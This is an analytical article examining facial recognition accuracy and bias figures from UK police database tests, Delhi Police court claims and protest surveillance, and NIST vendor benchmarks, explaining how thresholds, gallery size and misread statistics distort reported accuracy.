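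The Police National Database lets every British force search about 19 million custody photographs. Forces run about 25,000 face searches a month with Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how testers used still photographs of the same volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 pictures. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who weren't.

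Without a threshold, the right picture came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results when the testers required a minimum score. A false match is a search for somebody outside the gallery that returned at least one person.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False match rate, everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
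| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The widely quoted 9.9% is therefore the false match rate for Black women at a threshold of 0.80. It doesn't mean that 9.9% of Black women become suspects, or that 9.9% of the matches police receive are wrong. At the same threshold, the rate was 5.3% for Asian men, 3.0% for Asian women, 0.4% for Black men and zero for white men, so neither "women" nor "Black people" describes the pattern well. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* wrongly lists older people among the groups with higher error rates.

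Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Black women had false positives almost 100 times as often as white women at certain settings. This matches the 0.80 row, but the white women's 0.1% is about one false positive in 800 searches, and one more would have halved the ratio. At 0.70 the ratio was below five, even though the software wrongly matched Black women in most searches. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 made the ratio about 20 times larger but shrank the gap between the two groups' rates from 57 percentage points to 10. The gap seems the better guide to harm because it measures how many extra people the software wrongly picks out.

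At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software now missed some groups more often than others. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones, and the laboratory judged these differences significant. So the software had no setting at which it treated everyone alike and also found nearly everyone.

A false match in a retrospective search harms the person wrongly returned from the database, not the unknown person in the submitted picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if the people in the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the wrong top matches. Black women would be 1% and 9%, and white men 69% and 29%. These estimates assume a gallery with equal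 numbers from each group. The real database presumably holds far more white men, so their share of the wrong matches would be higher.

The size of the test gallery is a bigger problem. For live use, the laboratory scaled its error rates down to the size of working watchlists. The national database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so the rates for searching it would have to be scaled up. By the formula 1−(1−p)^N, a false match rate of 0.2% at 0.85 would become roughly a fifth of all searches for people who aren't in the database. This estimate is probably too high, because false matches cluster in a few people who resemble many others. But even at 0.90, zero false matches in 3,914 searches would be compatible with a rate of several per cent on the full database.

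The Home Office described the results much more gently. Its *Summary* says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person is in the database, but is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It doesn't give the setting. If the 99% figure comes from searches with a threshold, the table shows that the threshold must have been about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, the false match rate for Black women was at least 9.9%.

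The "limited" circumstances may be searches for people who aren't in the database. Nobody has published how common those searches are, but they would include any search for someone the police have never arrested. The test pictures were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike a lot of CCTV, so 99% is probably too high for everyday searches.

### Why the police reversed the higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey found from the council's documents that it did so because the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14% and forces complained of losing "investigative leads".

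At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 to 3,500 searches with a possible match. A possible match may be the wrong person, so the drop is not necessarily the loss of effectiveness that the documents describe. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The police lost three-quarters of their possible matches, so either most of the lost matches were wrong or the higher threshold removed a much larger share of correct matches when the pictures were poorer than the laboratory's. Probably both happened. The forces could have found out by following up a sample of the lost matches and counting how many were the right person.

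There is a fair argument for the lower threshold, because a match is only a lead, and a detective with nothing but a bad picture of a rapist may reasonably want to see ten doubtful faces instead of none. Pete Fussey, co-author of the Essex study of the London trials, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police may also have had a middle option. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.85 kept the detection rate at 97.4% and cut the false match rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. It is unclear whether the forces tried anything like it, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold they use.

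The public learned all this only in December 2025, when the Home Office published the final report. Ministers had first heard of the bias in October 2024 and had received the report in April 2025, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem just a week before publication and was disappointed, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

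By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake. The APCC (2025), the association of elected police commissioners, knew of no individual case of harm but attributed this more to luck than to design.

The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) has tested it too. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* makes a weaker claim, that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software could also meet that standard for false matches, since the laboratory found no significant variation at a threshold of 0.85. The threshold the police choose for the new software therefore matters, especially if forces complain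 again about losing leads.

### What inspectors found in 2026

The case for a low threshold depends on people catching the software's mistakes. The Home Office *Summary* says that a trained operator and an investigator both review possible matches, and that investigators "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry". The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches and whether the bias had affected anyone.

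The inspectors reported in November 2026, and their findings contradict that "always". Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and some acted without making enough other enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

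Some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which make a reliable match less likely. No threshold fully solves that problem, because a low one returns more strangers and a high one may reject the right person as well as strangers.

Police forces ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog by a company that sells face comparison software. The 74% includes both right and wrong matches, so it is not an accuracy rate. It is well above the 56% from 2024, but the difference could be due to a different way of counting, different pictures or a lower threshold.

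CaraComp also reports that police did not always log their use of the software. A false match could therefore make someone a suspect without any record of why, and that person would be left out of a count of the people harmed.

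## Delhi: "2% accuracy" and the "80% match"

Delhi Police first obtained face recognition software to look for missing children. They later cited a Delhi High Court case, Sadhan Haldar v State, as their authority for buying it. Haldar's daughter Sheela had disappeared in July 2014, when she was 13, and in May 2017 he asked the court to make the police find her. The judges then asked about all the children missing from the city, in the order *Sadhan Haldar Versus The State NCT of Delhi* (2018).

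Two figures from court hearings, "2%" and "less than 1%", became the usual evidence that the software didn't work. Neither came with a total.

### Nearly 3,000 children in four days

In early 2018 the High Court told the police to try a private company's software for two weeks, starting by 20 February, because the government couldn't say when its own would be ready, Deccan Herald reported. In April the Ministry of Women and Child Development told the court that the police had used the software on 45,000 children in children's homes and had recognised 2,930 of them between 6 and 10 April, according to NewsMobile.

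The 2,930 were 6.5% of the children in the trial, but the software's detection rate is unknown because the reports don't show how many of the 45,000 had a picture in the database of missing children. If 3,000 did, the software found almost all of them, but if 30,000 did, it found fewer than one in ten.

It is also unclear how many of the matches were correct. In *Technology helps police identify 3,000 missing children in four days*, Hudson (2018) wrote that officers were still reuniting the children with their families. According to Best Practice AI's *New Delhi Police reunites 2900 children who were in temporary care institutions*, the police had already returned all 2,930. Hudson also places the 45,000 children in Delhi, but that is about half of his figure of roughly 90,000 children in care institutions across India, so the trial probably covered homes in other states too.

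### "Only two per cent match"

On 23 August 2018 Rahul Mehra, a lawyer for Delhi Police, told the High Court, "The software is not good. There is only two per cent match." NDTV ran the story under the headline *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018). Mehra was speaking in a separate case from Haldar's, on a petition brought by the brother of a missing woman. The judges had suggested using the software to look for some of the eight women still missing from an illegal placement agency.

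NDTV didn't report what the 2% was a percentage of. It can't be the share of the eight women that the software found, since finding just one of them would be 12.5%. Suppose the police had searched for 1,000 missing people. If 2% was the share of searches that produced a match, the software returned 20 matches, and all 20 could have been right. If 2% was the share of matches that were right, the software might have returned 1,000 matches, 980 of them wrong. Mehra may even have meant a similarity score of 2% in a single search.

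The 2% figure might come from the April trial. Hudson puts the number of missing children in India at almost 200,000, and 2,930 is about 1.5% of that. This would round to 2% if the exact total was below about 195,000. This is only a guess, but it shows how officials could have presented the same result as a triumph in April and a failure in August. The two statements may also have been about different products. Best Practice AI names Vision Box as the supplier of the trial software, but the police bought two systems from Innefu Labs, according to tender documents reported by the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism.

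The Hans India (2018) reported that in December 2018 the judges in Haldar's case asked how many cases the police had used the software in since 2016. That number would have helped to explain the percentages, but India TV's account of the next hearing, in January 2019, doesn't give one. It reports that 19,916 children had gone missing from Delhi in three years, that 5,160 of them were still missing, and that the software had not helped to solve a single case. If 2% had been the share of Delhi's missing children found with the software, it would have found about 400.

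### Below 1%, and boys matched with girls

In August 2019 the judges asked why the number of children matched was "even less than one per cent". The ministry blamed the version of the software the police had bought, saying it sometimes matched pictures of missing boys with girls, according to Business Standard's *HC asks Delhi police to consider upgrading its facial recognition software* (2019).

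The judges' wording suggests a share of children, probably of all the missing children the police had searched for. Such a figure depends on the database as well as the software:

share of children matched = share with a picture in the database × detection rate

Delhi Police told the court that very few states had uploaded their data. If only 1% of the children had a picture in the database, software that recognised 90% of those children would match 0.9% of all the children, so very good software could have produced the same figure. The judges seem to have taken both explanations seriously, because they told the police to look for an upgrade and the ministry to connect more states, especially Bihar, Assam and West Bengal.

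The software's confusion of boys with girls is better evidence against it, because a match between a boy and a girl is almost certainly wrong. But the ministry said only that this happened "sometimes". If the police searched without a threshold, every search would have returned some faces, and a few of those faces might have been of the other sex.

| Date | Claim | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 2,930 children recognised | About 45,000 children in homes (6.5%) |
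| August 2018 | "Two per cent match" | Not stated |
| January 2019 | No missing-child case solved | Number of cases searched not stated |
| August 2019 | Under 1% of children matched | Probably missing children searched for |

Later writers treated these figures as measurements of the same thing. In January 2020, Marda (2020) called the August 2019 figure an "accuracy rate" in *View*. Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation with the Indian news site The Wire, says accuracy dropped from 2% to below 1%, although the two figures may not be comparable.

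The same article contrasts the 2% with an FBI test in which one search in seven missed a person who was in the database "despite" an accuracy of 86%. The two FBI figures describe the same result, because one in seven is about 14%, the remainder after 86%. The FBI's 86% was a detection rate, but nobody has shown that Delhi's 2% was also a detection rate.

In 2025, in another case, the High Court asked Delhi Police whether they had any AI software for tracing missing people, according to Bar and Bench. The police had by then owned face recognition software for about seven years.

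### What the police meant by 80%

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, asked the police under India's right-to-information law how they used the software. The police refused to give details in 2020, citing commercial confidence and trade secrets, News18 (2020) reported. In July 2022 the Central Information Commission, which enforces the law, called the police's replies about the technology "patently incorrect" and ordered new ones, according to ThePrint's *CIC directs Delhi Police to disclose accurate information on facial-recognition technology*.

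In the new replies, dated 25 July 2022, the police said they treated matches above 80% similarity as positive and matches below it as "false positive" results that needed corroborative evidence. *Explained*, by Tripathi and Jain, who worked for the foundation, objects that the police gave no reason for choosing 80%.

An 80% similarity score does not mean that the software is right 80% of the time. At a threshold of 0.80, the software for Britain's national police database returned a wrong match in 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the test gallery, not 20%. Delhi's software has its own scale, so its error rate at 80% could be much higher or much lower. Only a test on people with known identities would show which.

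The score also isn't the chance that two pictures show the same person, because that chance depends on who is in the database as well. The News Minute's *Explained* collects reports that put the Delhi database at between 20,000 and 350,000 records. By the scaling rule, the largest of these would produce about 17 times as many false matches as the smallest at the same threshold. If the person in the picture isn't in the database, every match is wrong, however high the score.

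The match score is even less a measure of the chance that someone is guilty. A correct match identifies a person, but someone filmed near a riot may simply live on that street.

The police also used "false positive" confusingly, applying it to every result below the threshold, right or wrong, instead of to wrong matches above it. Anushka Jain, who filed the request, told Wired that the police would keep investigating people who scored below their own threshold. Checking low scores makes some sense, because a blurred picture of the right person may well score below 80%. But the police gave no lower limit in their reply, and a search always has a closest match, even when that person is a stranger.

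Wired's *The Low Threshold for Face Recognition in New Delhi* (2022) reports that the police also promised to investigate positive matches further before taking any legal action. Both kinds of match were therefore supposed to lead to more checks, and it is hard to see what practical difference the 80% threshold made.

### How similarity became accuracy

Journalists soon reported the threshold as an accuracy rate. Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* (2022) reports that the Economic Times wrote that the system peaked at 80% accuracy. Biometric Update had to correct its own article on the same point. Wired described the threshold as "80 percent accuracy" and compared it with a US test in which systems were at least 99.5% accurate. The comparison makes Delhi's software look about forty times as error-prone, although only the US figure came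 from counting errors.

Outlook India's *Explained* first calls the 80% figure "similarity" and later "accuracy". National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* reports an accuracy rate of 80%, then quotes a correct explanation that the figure measures similarity. But the same quoted source infers a 20% margin of error, which again treats similarity as accuracy. In 2026, Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a briefing for people studying for India's civil service exams, still called the threshold an "accuracy rate of 80 per cent".

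The critics were right that the police had not justified their 80% threshold. But it was a mistake to read that threshold as 80% accuracy. This could have made the force look worse than it was, since 80% might have been a strict setting on its software's scale, or better than it was, since accuracy on poor riot footage might have been far below 80%.

### Amazon and the members of Congress

Several of the reports on Delhi cited a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software, at its default threshold of 80%, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of people who had been arrested. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and people of colour were overrepresented among them. Congress has 535 members, so if the ACLU searched for all of them, about 5% of searches produced a wrong match, not the 20% that a reader might infer from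 the threshold.

Amazon replied that 80% was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs but not for identifying people. Biometric Update reports that the company recommended 95%. Amazon's reply was a reasonable objection to treating the 28 matches as typical of careful police use, but a weaker defence of the product, because Amazon had chosen 80% as the default and a police force might never change it.

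Amazon itself said Rekognition's default threshold was too low for police work, which left little doubt on that point. The dispute did not settle whether the software would be good enough at 95%. A higher threshold would have removed some or all of the 28 wrong matches, but we can't tell from them how many correct matches it would also have removed.

The test was only indirect evidence about Delhi's system. The Pulitzer Center article calls Amazon's default "the same threshold used by the Delhi Police". The number is the same, but it is on a different product's scale. Only a similar test of Delhi's system could have shown whether it made the same mistakes.

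### The 2020 riot cases

The police used face recognition heavily after communal violence in north-east Delhi in February 2020. In March, the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that the software had identified 1,922 perpetrators. At the time, The Quint's *Can Face Recognition Technology Accurately Identify Delhi Rioters?* pointed out that the public didn't know which software this was or who had made it. But Delhi officers quoted by The Hindu said their software could, at best, marginally narrow down a list of suspects.

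In 2022 the police said that they had used the technology to investigate more than 750 riot cases and had presented the results as evidence. The Pulitzer Center article divides 750 by the total of 758 cases and describes 98.9% of them as "solved" with face recognition, though the police had only said that they used it in those cases. The article also divides Shah's 1,922 by the 2,619 people arrested up to 2024, to get 73%. But Shah was counting people identified by March 2020, some of whom the police may never have arrested.

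In one case, over the killing of police officer Ratan Lal, the investigating officer said his team had identified all 29 accused with Innefu's software and a program for enhancing images. A defence lawyer said officers took pictures of people from street cameras and compared them with faces in three videos filmed by onlookers. If so, the police were checking whether a man on one street was the man throwing stones in another video, as well as searching a database of criminals. The published figures for the software don't cover that kind of comparison.

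The lawyer for one of the accused, whom the article calls Ali, said that the stone-thrower wore a white jacket and that Ali, who was filmed on the main road, did not. Ali spent more than four and a half years in jail awaiting trial. Another man, whom the article calls Mohammed, said the police had mistaken him for somebody at least five inches taller in similar clothes. The Wire also found that police had identified some of the accused from side views or even from behind, where the software has no face to compare.

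The article concludes that the police arrested both men solely because of face recognition. That may be right, but it rests largely on their lawyers' accounts, and the police did not answer The Wire's questions. A formal identification parade, in which a witness picks the suspect out of a group, would have been an independent check. The Wire examined court papers for at least 50 accused people and found no such parade for any of them.

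Courts have granted bail to 27 of the 29 accused in the Ratan Lal case and discharged one. In several cases, judges granting bail said the trial would have to examine whether the footage was authentic and the analysis valid. They did not rule that the matches were wrong, or that the matches were good enough to convict anyone.

The article also cites press reports that more than 80% of the riot cases heard so far ended in acquittal or discharge. This is a poor record for the investigations, but it isn't the software's error rate. A case can fail because a witness withdraws, or because the prosecution identifies the right man but can't prove what he did. Comparing cases with and without face recognition would help, but the police used it in nearly all of them.

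### 2025: solved cases and no error rate

Delhi Police had not disclosed the accuracy of their software by July 2025, although The Wire had asked several times. Innefu advertised 99.7% accuracy on its website, but its chief executive refused to comment.

The police publicised successes more readily. *Israeli facial recognition tech helps crack 120 cases* (Rawat, 2025) reports that the north district credited a system from Corsight, whose software the National Physical Laboratory later tested, with solving 126 cases between September 2024 and April 2025. Like the 450 arrests that South Wales Police cited in 2018, this count may show that the software was useful, but readers can't judge the software's accuracy without the number of searches and wrong matches.

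### The 2,873 people at Jantar Mantar

In summer 2026, students protested at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over a leaked medical entrance exam. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) reports that the police used live face recognition there, including a van with eight cameras that compared faces with police databases. The police told the Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*.

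The police denied monitoring the whole crowd, but any such system has to scan everybody's face to find out who is on the list. They also said that their database covered people accused of serious offences. By their own count, though, only 989 of the 2,873 had serious criminal records, according to Hindustan Times' *Murder, rape, narcotics* (2026).

London's published records allow a rough comparison, though they count alerts, while Delhi Police count people.

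| | Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Delhi Police, 20 to 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | None reported |
| Matches | 2,077 alerts | 2,873 people |
| False matches | 10 | None reported by police |
| List searched | More than 16,000 people | 20,000 to 350,000 records, in press reports |

At London's rate of about one alert for every 1,500 faces, the Delhi cameras would have needed to scan about 4.4 million faces to produce 2,873 alerts. The crowd peaked at more than 10,000, according to *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026), a legal challenge to the surveillance. If 10,000 people had come every day for a week, each would have had to pass a camera about 62 times a day. With 50,000 people a day, it would still have been about 12 times. So the software probably matched people far more often than London's does.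 That could be because the database was larger, more people in the crowd had records, or many of the matches were wrong.

Civilsdaily describes a newspaper's check of police, jail and court records for 205 of the people the software had flagged, most of them accused of murder or rape. At least 25 had been in jail on the day the software placed them at the protest, so those matches were clearly wrong.

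Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) gives the share of wrong matches as 25 of 2,873, or 0.9%, which counts the 2,668 people nobody had checked as correct matches. Among the 205 whose records were checked, the share is 12%. Even that is a minimum, because the check could expose an error only if the person had been in jail. Someone who was at home that day would still count as a correct match.

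The true share of wrong matches could be much higher. If half the people in the database accused of such crimes were in jail, and the software was as likely to confuse a protester with a prisoner as with someone who was free, the 25 would be about half the errors. Roughly 50 of the 205 matches (24%) would then be wrong. If only a quarter were in jail, about 100 matches (49%) would be wrong.

These estimates assume ordinary false matches, but the dates suggest that something else may have happened. The system flagged 21 of the 25 on a single day, 25 July. Rahim cites a Times of India headline from 24 July that already put the number identified at 2,500. If that was right, 22 of the 25 known errors came from the last 370 or so people added to the list. The police had installed more cameras on the night of 23 July, which might have made matches less reliable, or somebody may have attached the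 wrong names to a batch of pictures.

On 1 September the Supreme Court quashed the criminal cases arising from the protests but allowed the government to proceed against the 2,873. The police say a match triggers no action by itself and that officers will first verify whether the person was there. If the police published the results of those checks, including how many people they could not confirm were there, Delhi would have its first useful figure for how often a match is wrong.

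## NIST's vendor tests and the "99% accurate" claim

Other companies besides Innefu have advertised an accuracy above 99%. Vendors often take such figures from tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. The tests are large and independent, but a figure like 99.85% only measures how often one version of the software found people under one set of conditions.

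### How NIST tests software

Developers choose whether to take part. They send NIST a compiled program that it can run but not inspect, and NIST runs every entry on the same pictures, which the developers never see. The main set in 2018 contained 26.6 million fairly well-controlled photographs of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*). NIST also uses visa photographs, webcam pictures, side views and pictures from border crossings and kiosks.

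The program that NIST tests may not be the one a police force buys. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes the programs that developers submitted in November 2018 as prototypes from mostly commercial laboratories. Versions from the same company can also differ greatly. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), one NEC entry missed about twenty times as many people as another, though it prepared templates much faster.

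Some of the tests cover verification, or one-to-one matching, in which the software decides whether two pictures show the same person, as at a passport gate. Others cover search, or one-to-many matching, in which it compares one picture with a whole gallery. The same software looks much better in verification than in a search. NIST often reports verification at a false match rate of one in a million. If software made errors at that rate in each comparison, a search of 1.6 million pictures would return at least one stranger about 80% of the time (1−(1−p)^N, where p is the false match rate and N is the number of pictures).

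NIST reports search results in two ways. In "investigation", as in the British police's retrospective searches, the software returns a ranked list of faces without applying a threshold. In "identification", it returns only faces that score above a threshold, which NIST often sets so that 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery return at least one face.

The same product can have different accuracy figures depending on which of the two is used. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's page about its results from March 2023, gives both for a gallery of 12 million mugshots. Its algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.13% of searches, and missed the right person in 0.65% at the 0.3% threshold. The company could have advertised 99.87% or 99.35% accuracy. In at least 0.52% of searches, the right person came first but scored too low to count as a match.

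### What "99.85% accurate" leaves out

In July 2024 ID Tech Wire, a trade news site, reported an accuracy of 99.85% for NEC. The figure comes from a miss rate of 0.15%:

accuracy = 1 − miss rate = 1 − 0.0015 = 99.85%

"Accuracy" here is the detection rate, which excludes false alerts. NEC's miss rate was for a threshold at which 0.1% of searches for unlisted people return a match. With a looser threshold, the company could have reported a higher accuracy, but more innocent people would have been matched.

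Suppose a system with this detection rate scans a crowd of 100,000, of whom 100 are on the watchlist. It finds practically all of the 100. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 100 people who aren't on the list, so half its alerts are wrong. At the 0.3% rate that NIST often uses, it flags about 300 of them, so 75% of its alerts are wrong. The system could be called "99.85% accurate" at either false alert rate.

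Those 300 false alerts overstate what to expect on a London street, because NIST's galleries are much bigger than a watchlist. A watchlist of 16,000 is a hundredth of the size of a gallery of 1.6 million, so by the scaling rule the same threshold would produce about three false alerts in the crowd. A search of Britain's national database, which has 19 million photographs, would produce false matches more often. The threshold that returned a stranger in 0.3% of searches with 1.6 million pictures would do so in about 3.5% of searches for people who weren't in the database.

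Of the figures from laboratory tests, the miss rate is the poorest guide to performance on the street. NIST's setting of a 0.3% false alert rate against 12 million pictures is equivalent to one false alert for every four billion comparisons, close to London's rate of about one in five billion in 2026. At that setting, the best algorithm in March 2023 missed 0.12% of people. At the threshold London now uses, NEC's software missed volunteers on 21% of their walks past the camera in the British street test. The software versions differed, but most of the gap must come from testing on people walking past a camera rather than on mugshots.

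### Older, poorer and more numerous pictures

*Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, by the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, counts how many algorithms stayed above a given accuracy as NIST made the task harder. The counts are for April 2023, at a false alert rate of 0.3%.

| Search picture and gallery | Detection rate above | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot, against 1.6 million mugshots | 99% | 45 of 105 |
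| Mugshot, against 3 million mugshots taken 12 or more years apart from it | 99% | 3 |
| Webcam picture, against 1.6 million mugshots | 99% | 3 |
| Side view, against 1.6 million mugshots | 90% | 3 |

So more than half the algorithms fell short of 99% even on the easiest of these tasks. The second row, where the count falls from 45 to three, changes both the gallery size and the age of the pictures. Age probably mattered more, at least for the best products, since the leading algorithm detected 99.88% of people in a gallery of 12 million when the pictures were newer.

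That 99.88% was the French company Idemia's result. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that Idemia had "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces". But 12 million is the number of people in the gallery, not the number of successful searches.

In NIST's identification tests, a bigger gallery leads to more misses rather than more false alerts. NIST holds the false alert rate at 0.3%, so it needs a stricter threshold for 12 million pictures than for 1.6 million. When there is no threshold, misses rise because the closest stranger in a bigger gallery looks more like the person in the search picture.

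Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests, reports results on ageing from a Clearview AI algorithm in a talk, *Face Recognition* (2026). In a search against 1.6 million border photographs, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had first been photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60. Delhi Police bought their software to find missing children, and a child who disappeared at 13 could easily have been gone for years before anyone ran a search.

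Poor pictures can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that images of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high similarity scores between strangers. A search using a blurred CCTV image may therefore return the wrong person with a high score instead of returning nobody. In its report on the 2018 entries, NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the right match scored too low to rely on without a human decision.

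Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They found it even when the search photo showed him in full side view. Three photos still caused trouble. For one, the portrait came up first but with a weak score. For another, one algorithm ranked it 15th, and for the third it wasn't in the top 50. These results show how good the best software has become and that it still has limits, though one man's photos don't amount to a test.

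NIST's test of faces in video, published in 2017, was closer to live police use. Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows* says the more accurate algorithms identified between about 60% and over 99% of people, depending on the images and the setting. Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images* explains that NIST limited the galleries to 48,000 pictures because face images from video are of lower quality. The software has improved a lot since, so the 60% figure is out of date, but people in the street still don't face the camera.

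NIST tests an algorithm on pictures it already has, so it doesn't test whether a camera would have taken a usable picture. The US Department of Homeland Security tested this in 2022 by having 575 volunteers walk through four camera systems in small groups. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the best combination of camera and software identified 97.4% of people in groups of two, the median 93% and the worst 64.4%. The department attributed about 97% of the errors to the cameras and 3% to the matching software, which is the only part a buyer can compare using NIST results.

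Scores can also rise when the test pictures change. Some of NIST's images were side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts or photographs hanging on a wall. NIST (2021) reported that handling these images differently had lowered every algorithm's miss rate. The change probably made the results more realistic, but an improvement between two editions of the report could be due to the pictures as well as the software.

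### "Number one"

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's search scenarios, including the gallery of 12 million mugshots. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on visa and border pictures than its 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't include a miss rate or a false alert rate. A 40% improvement could mean that the miss rate fell from 5% to 3%, which would find another 200 people in every 10,000 searches, or from 0.2% to 0.12%, which would find another eight. The difference matters to British police because the Home Office has bought Idemia's software for the national police database.

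NIST's rankings have so many categories that a lot of companies can claim to lead one. In March, the American developer ROC (2025) said in a headline that it ranked first, but wrote in the text that it was second among Western providers across all the search tests. In September it called itself the leading American vendor. In 2021 Trueface came 16th of 189 entries in one category and 15th of 133 in another. Biometric Update's *Trueface among Western facial recognition accuracy leaders with high scores* quotes an executive describing this as "a top-three ranking amongst western competitors". That may well be true, but the test also included Chinese, Russian and other competitors.

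Even a real first place may not mean good performance. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* announced in 2020 that the company was "#1 worldwide" on side views. The company also reported that its algorithm missed 39% of them at a false alert rate of 0.1%. In March 2026, Iris ID's best placing in NIST's verification tests was 112th, on border photographs, but its algorithm missed only 1.08% of matches at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Verification is an easier task, so this doesn't make Iris ID's software better than Paravision's. But a buyer couldn't tell from either placing how many people the software would miss.

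The rankings also change quickly. In August 2026 the gaps between vendors were narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). By mid-September TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, had risen sharply in the search table (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*). In October NIST began requiring new entrants to meet a minimum verification standard before joining the search test (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). With the weakest newcomers excluded, "16th of 189" would be a slightly better result than before.

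NIST warns that naming a product in its reports doesn't mean it recommends or endorses the product, and Grother says in his slides that the benchmarks are not a certification. He does say that a face search will succeed "100% of the time", but only if the algorithm is a leading recent one, the database has a fairly recent picture of the person, and the search picture is unaltered and of reasonable quality. Even then he makes exceptions for twins, covered faces and deliberate deception, among other things. Police using live cameras can choose the algorithm, but they don't control whether a wanted man walks past or which way he looks.

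The Metropolitan Police have been more careful about NIST than some of the vendors, as Lindsey Chiswick's remark about the missing operational scenarios showed.

### The 2019 demographic study

In December 2019 NIST published NISTIR 8280, a study of how error rates differ between groups of people. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18 million pictures of 8 million people, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. In an annex, NIST explains that it used the same threshold for everybody within each algorithm, set to give about one false match in 33,000 mugshot comparisons.

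According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's summary of the study, many algorithms produced more false matches for West African, East African and East Asian people than for eastern Europeans. They also produced more for women than for men, and more for children and elderly people than for the middle-aged. But NIST found the differences in false positives "undetectable" in the most accurate search algorithms. Each finding is true of some of the 189 algorithms, so critics who quote the first and vendors who quote the second can both be right.

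As with the British database software, the ratio between groups' error rates gives a very different impression from the absolute gap. In NIST's later verification tests, the false match rate for the worst-affected group was often more than 100 times the rate for the least-affected group, while the absolute difference was often below one percentage point. For example, a rate of one in 1,000 is 100 times a rate of one in 100,000, but the difference is about 0.1 percentage points.

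That looks negligible for a passport gate, but not for a search. In searches against 10,000 pictures of strangers of the person's own sex and ethnicity, the lower rate would produce a false match about 10% of the time and the higher rate nearly always. A police force using this software would have to set the threshold much higher before searching for anyone in the worse-affected group.

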